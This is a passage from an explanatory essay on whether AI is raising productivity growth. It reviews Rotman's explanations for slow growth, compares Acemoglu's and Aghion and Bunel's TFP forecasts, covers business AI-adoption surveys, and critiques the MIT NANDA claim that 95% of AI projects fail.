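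The official figure for 2025 was lower, at 2.1%, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. Growth between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025 was 2.5%, closer to his estimate. Neither figure is a clear break from the recent trend, since the bureau in March 2026 put average growth since the end of 2019 at 2.2% a year. Productivity had therefore been growing at about this pace since before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. This is one reason Carollo and colleagues doubted that generative AI caused the pickup, although they expect it to have large and lasting effects eventually.

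Brynjolfsson's reading also fits poorly with his own model, in which the payoff comes after investment in reorganisation has slowed. Most American firms have barely started reorganising. Carollo and colleagues found that most were using AI lightly or not at all. Furman told Feng that perhaps 10% of firms had worked out how to use AI and were gaining a lot from it, while some others had become temporarily less productive because they had hired people to experiment with AI and had little to show for it yet. He took this as a reason for optimism and expected productivity growth to rise to about 2.5% a year.

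Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, was less hopeful. He calculated that the growth in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025 had not come from total factor productivity (TFP), and that TFP was falling in 2026. This is evidence against the idea that the gains have begun to arrive, but a supporter of the J-curve could answer that measured TFP should fall during the investment phase.

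Company surveys leave the same doubt. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, yet more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5% a year. What they reported about the past three years is better evidence than their forecasts, though managers may not notice small gains.

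The clearest effect of AI on the American economy so far has come from spending on AI itself. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the rush to build data centres. Spending on the centres and their equipment had reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. But because companies import most of the equipment, the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The accompanying stock market boom, which encourages people to spend more, brought the total to about 0.6%.

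These estimates cover only demand, not productivity gains. Furman believed that AI was starting to raise productivity slightly, but called the signs of this "debatable and not large". If the boom ends, the extra demand disappears, which in his simulation lowers GDP growth by about half a percentage point in the following year. But companies that had learned to produce more per hour would still be able to do so.

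## What did Rotman think was holding growth back?

Rotman developed his explanation over three years. In June 2016 he wrote that digital technology had not changed the largest industries. In June 2018 he added that firms were using it to replace workers without creating new kinds of work. In February 2019 he added that new ideas were becoming more expensive to find. From 2024 he also blamed the companies that build AI.

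### Industries that computers barely changed

In his June 2016 essay for MIT Technology Review, Rotman named health care, manufacturing and transport as the large industries that digital technology had yet to transform. His figures came from Michael Mandel, an economist at the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. Mandel estimated that "physical industries", which include manufacturing and health care, made up 80% of the American economy but only 35% of its investment in information technology. Productivity was growing by 0.9% a year in these industries, compared with 2.8% in "digital industries" such as finance and business services.

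Mandel's digital industries therefore spent about seven times as much on information technology per dollar of output as the physical industries did. Weighted by size, the two growth rates average 1.3%, which was the national rate at the time. An extra percentage point of growth in the physical industries would add 0.8 points to the national rate, compared with 0.2 points for the same increase in the digital industries.

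These figures show where growth was slow, but they don't show that more computers would have sped it up. A bank deals mostly in information, which software can process directly, while a nurse or a bricklayer works with people and things. That difference could explain both why banks buy more software and why their productivity grows faster. The figures also cover only one period, and physical industries could explain the slowdown only if they lost more growth after 2004 than digital ones did.

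Mandel himself expected growth to pick up as firms learned to apply the technology. Autor, the MIT labour economist, pointed to problems that computing could not solve. "The fact that you have cheaper computers doesn't allow you to store energy," he told Rotman. Expensive, heavy batteries were holding back electric cars and renewable power, and Autor saw similar bottlenecks in education and health care.

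Rotman complained that businesses and investors had largely abandoned such problems. MIT Technology Review's 2016 list of the smartest companies included far fewer materials and energy firms than its first list in 2010, and some of the earlier firms had failed. Mandel had also found that American employers had significantly fewer chemists and materials scientists than a few years before. One reason, Rotman wrote in his 2019 article for the magazine, is that a new material takes 15 to 20 years to develop, but venture capitalists generally want their money back within seven.

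He also blamed the loss of factories. Andy Grove, a former chief executive of Intel, had argued in 2010 that companies work out how to make an invention affordable when they start to mass-produce it, so a country that gives up manufacturing may lose later industries too. Batteries support Grove's argument. By 2019 Rotman reported that batteries and solar panels were getting steadily cheaper, largely because of better manufacturing and larger scale. One of Autor's bottlenecks was easing without the new materials that Rotman had thought necessary.

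### Replacing workers for little gain

Rotman suggested in a 2018 article for MIT Technology Review that firms were using many new technologies "to simply replace workers and not to create new tasks and occupations." This seems backwards as an explanation of weak productivity, because replacing workers should make productivity grow faster, as Atkinson argued in 2013.

Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo argue that the gain from automation depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker. They use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are only just good enough to be worth buying, such as automated telephone menus. Suppose a company pays workers $100 to do a task and a machine can do it for $97. The company buys the machine and the workers lose $100 in wages, but the economy saves only $3. If such tasks made up 5% of GDP, automating all of them would raise TFP by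 0.15%. A machine that did the work for $50 would displace just as many people but raise TFP by 2.5%.

This answers the objection for TFP, the measure that puzzled Rotman most in 2018. It works less well for labour productivity, which rises when a company replaces hours of work with equipment, even if the equipment saves little money. Labour productivity also slowed after 2004, so poor automation cannot be the whole explanation. The timing doesn't fit well either, because Acemoglu and Restrepo found that automation had been displacing American workers faster, and new tasks appearing more slowly, since about 1987, a period that includes the boom of 1995–2004.

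So far, few firms are using AI mainly to replace people. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reviewed a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26. Among firms using AI, 44% said it enhanced an employee's existing work, and only 10% said it had taken over an employee's task. About 2% reported that AI had reduced employment, and slightly more reported that it had increased it. But Rotman also worried about the lack of new tasks, and only 11% of the firms using AI said it had introduced one.

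Replacement may become more common as firms use AI more extensively. Among firms where AI had taken over some tasks, the share reporting that it had taken over "a large number" rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on the same survey, found that firms using AI in more parts of the business were more likely to have cut jobs.

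### Acemoglu's estimate for AI

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu used similar reasoning to forecast how much AI would add to TFP. He relied on Hulten's theorem, which implies that if AI makes some tasks cheaper, the gain for the whole economy is roughly those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average cost saving. He estimated that AI would raise TFP by at most 0.66% over ten years.

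The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got ten times as much. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
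| Labour's share of the value of the work | 53.5% | 57% |
| **Gain in TFP over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** |

Each result is the product of the four numbers above it (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066). No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply.

At least two of Acemoglu's inputs are out of date. The 20% figure comes from researchers' judgements in 2023 about which tasks language models could help with. The 27% figure is an average from experiments with early AI writing and customer-service tools. Current models can do longer and harder work, so both numbers are probably too low.

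The 23% is harder to judge. It comes from a study of how often a computer vision system would save enough in wages to pay for itself. The figure may be higher for general-purpose models, which can spread their cost over many more tasks, but whether automation is profitable also depends on how much a firm must change to use it. If the 23% and the labour share stay as they are and the other two inputs rise to Aghion and Bunel's levels, the gain is about 3% over ten years, or 0.3 percentage points a year. That is useful but much less than the productivity growth lost after 2004.

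Newer forecasts range even more widely. In scenarios for the AI company Anthropic, Anton Korinek and colleagues (2026) estimated TFP gains of 0.7% to 13.4% over six years.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that AI will cut the cost of existing tasks but objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy while setting aside the most important ways it could raise growth. The formula adds up savings on today's tasks, so it cannot capture, for example, a faster rate of invention, the subject of Rotman's 2019 article.

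### The rising cost of ideas

Rotman took his evidence from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Chad Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They treated growth from new ideas as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity. If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must be falling.

Computer chips are their best-known example. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chipmaking had therefore fallen by about 6.8% a year. It fell by around 5% a year for crop yields and 5.3% for the whole American economy. At that last rate, research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at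 the same pace.

Unlike Gordon, who thought the great inventions were largely used up, most economists Rotman consulted believed that big ideas remained but cost more to find. Ben Jones of Northwestern University blamed the "burden of knowledge". Scientists have more to learn before they can add anything, so they become most productive later in life and need larger teams. Van Reenen was optimistic about the paper's findings, since a country could keep growing if it was willing to pay for more research.

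The figure for the whole economy is less solid than the one for chips. It uses TFP growth to measure the output of ideas, so if companies are slow to adopt good inventions, researchers look less productive than they are. The chip and crop figures avoid this problem because they measure transistors and harvests directly. The decline in research productivity makes fast growth harder to sustain, but it does not explain why growth fell when it did, because the decline had gone on for decades, including the boom years of 1995–2004.

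### AI as a tool of invention

Rotman thought AI might contribute most to growth by making research cheaper. Chemists estimate that there are 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules, far more than anyone could test, and machine learning is good at predicting which ones are worth trying. Research depends on such predictions, and the economist Iain Cockburn of Boston University said machine learning could make them faster and cheaper "by orders of magnitude".

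But finding a promising molecule is only one step. If a drug takes ten years to develop and the search takes one year, an instant search still leaves nine years of work. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a chemist at the University of Toronto, was therefore trying to automate the whole laboratory, with software to design materials and a robot to make them. He expected to produce about 48 new materials every two days. Angel Guzman-Perez, a drug researcher at Amgen, told Rotman that many of his colleagues were sceptical because earlier methods for making and testing molecules in bulk had helped only a little.

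AI has since made real discoveries. In 2020 a team including Regina Barzilay, the MIT computer scientist who appears at the start of Rotman's article, used machine learning to identify halicin, a compound that kills several drug-resistant bacteria. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. OpenAI has announced a solution to a problem involving the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) cite that solution as a sign that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening.

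Products have come more slowly. Doctors still cannot prescribe halicin. In 2025 the company Insilico Medicine published promising results from a small trial of a lung drug whose target and molecule it had found with AI, but the drug still needed larger trials. A mathematical proof finished in a day can take decades to contribute anything to GDP.

Scott Stern had suggested waiting until 2050 to check for AI's effects, but Moll and Imas expect to see some sooner. They think 4–5% annual growth is a reasonable forecast for rich countries over the next 10 to 15 years, and that 10% is extremely unlikely. Even 4–5% would be far above recent growth, so they disagree more with AI companies' boldest forecasts than with Rotman's hopes.

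### Should AI companies or their customers change?

In 2016 Rotman mostly described businesses struggling to adopt digital technology. In *How to fine-tune AI for prosperity*, published in MIT Technology Review in August 2024, he focused on the companies supplying it. In a December 2025 exchange with Richard Waters, he blamed the priorities of AI companies more than slow adopters, because he thought these companies were not building what the largest parts of the economy needed.

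Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, has a similar complaint about her profession. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), she writes that almost all economic studies of AI focus on how much it will raise productivity, and few cover what the increase will be for. She argues that economic growth comes from meeting people's needs and wants.

James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, puts more of the responsibility on users. AI companies can supply the technology, but businesses have to adopt it and reorganise their work themselves. His company sells AI, so this position is expected, but it also fits the history of electricity, in which factory owners had to redesign their own buildings.

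In 2024 Rotman could point to a Census Bureau figure that only 5.4% of American firms used AI. By late 2025 about 10% did. The bureau then broadened its question, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. It had asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and now asks about "any of its business functions", which includes office work such as marketing. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. It was 25.0% at the start of November, after another change in wording. Adoption has grown quickly, but part of the apparent jump from 5.4% to 25% comes from the broader question.

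Other surveys give much higher figures. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the Census Bureau's estimate of 18% for December 2025 with an estimate of 78% from a survey of business executives a month earlier. The 78% figure is higher partly because it weights each firm by its number of employees, and large firms use AI more. The same weighting raises the Census Bureau's estimate only to 32%, so it doesn't explain the whole gap.

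The large industries Rotman discussed no longer all lag behind in using AI. In early October 2026, 27.6% of businesses in health care and social assistance used it, slightly more than the national average. In May, about 14% of retail businesses did, compared with 39.7% in the information sector, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

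Most of this use is shallow. More than half of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Executives in the international survey by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Tabarrok reports that 64% of adopters had changed nothing in their business to use AI, and only 15% had developed new ways of working. These figures support Manyika's view, though some businesses may have little reason to reorganise because AI doesn't suit their work.

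### The claim that 95% of AI projects fail

In December 2025 Rotman cited, and called telling, a much-repeated finding that 95% of companies' AI projects had failed to produce a return. The finding came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a research group at MIT. According to PPC Land's *MIT reveals 95% of GenAI initiatives fail*, the group reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences.

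The report's own numbers do not support a 95% failure rate. It says 60% of organisations had considered AI tools made for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. The other 95% therefore include organisations that never tried such a tool. Of those that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded. By comparison, about 83% of general chatbots went from pilot to regular use.

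The evidence for success was also thin. The researchers counted a tool as successful if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, and they described the figures as only "directionally accurate". If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations interviewed, 5% is two or three organisations. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quotes another critic, Werbach, who called on the group to publish its data or retract the report.

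NANDA also had a stake in the remedy it recommended. It blamed failures on AI tools that do not remember or learn, and proposed AI agents that do. According to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), NANDA was set up to design the technical foundations for an internet of such agents.

Later surveys give less extreme results. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 37% of respondents to a McKinsey survey credited AI with some increase in their organisation's earnings. That figure is also self-reported, and managers may want to justify their spending. In the larger and more careful survey by Yotzov and colleagues, most executives had seen no effect on productivity. This supports Rotman's view that most companies had gained little, but does not show that their projects had failed.

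MIT NANDA's interviews are more useful than its headline number for deciding whether the AI tools or the companies using them are at fault. A corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a specialised contract tool preferred ChatGPT for drafting, because the tool's summaries were rigid. But she would not rely on ChatGPT for important contracts either, since it forgot her clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes. Her complaints support Rotman, because reorganising her firm would not have fixed either product. Other findings suggest that the customers were at fault. The most successful mid-sized companies took about 90 days to go from a pilot to full use, while large ones took nine months or more.
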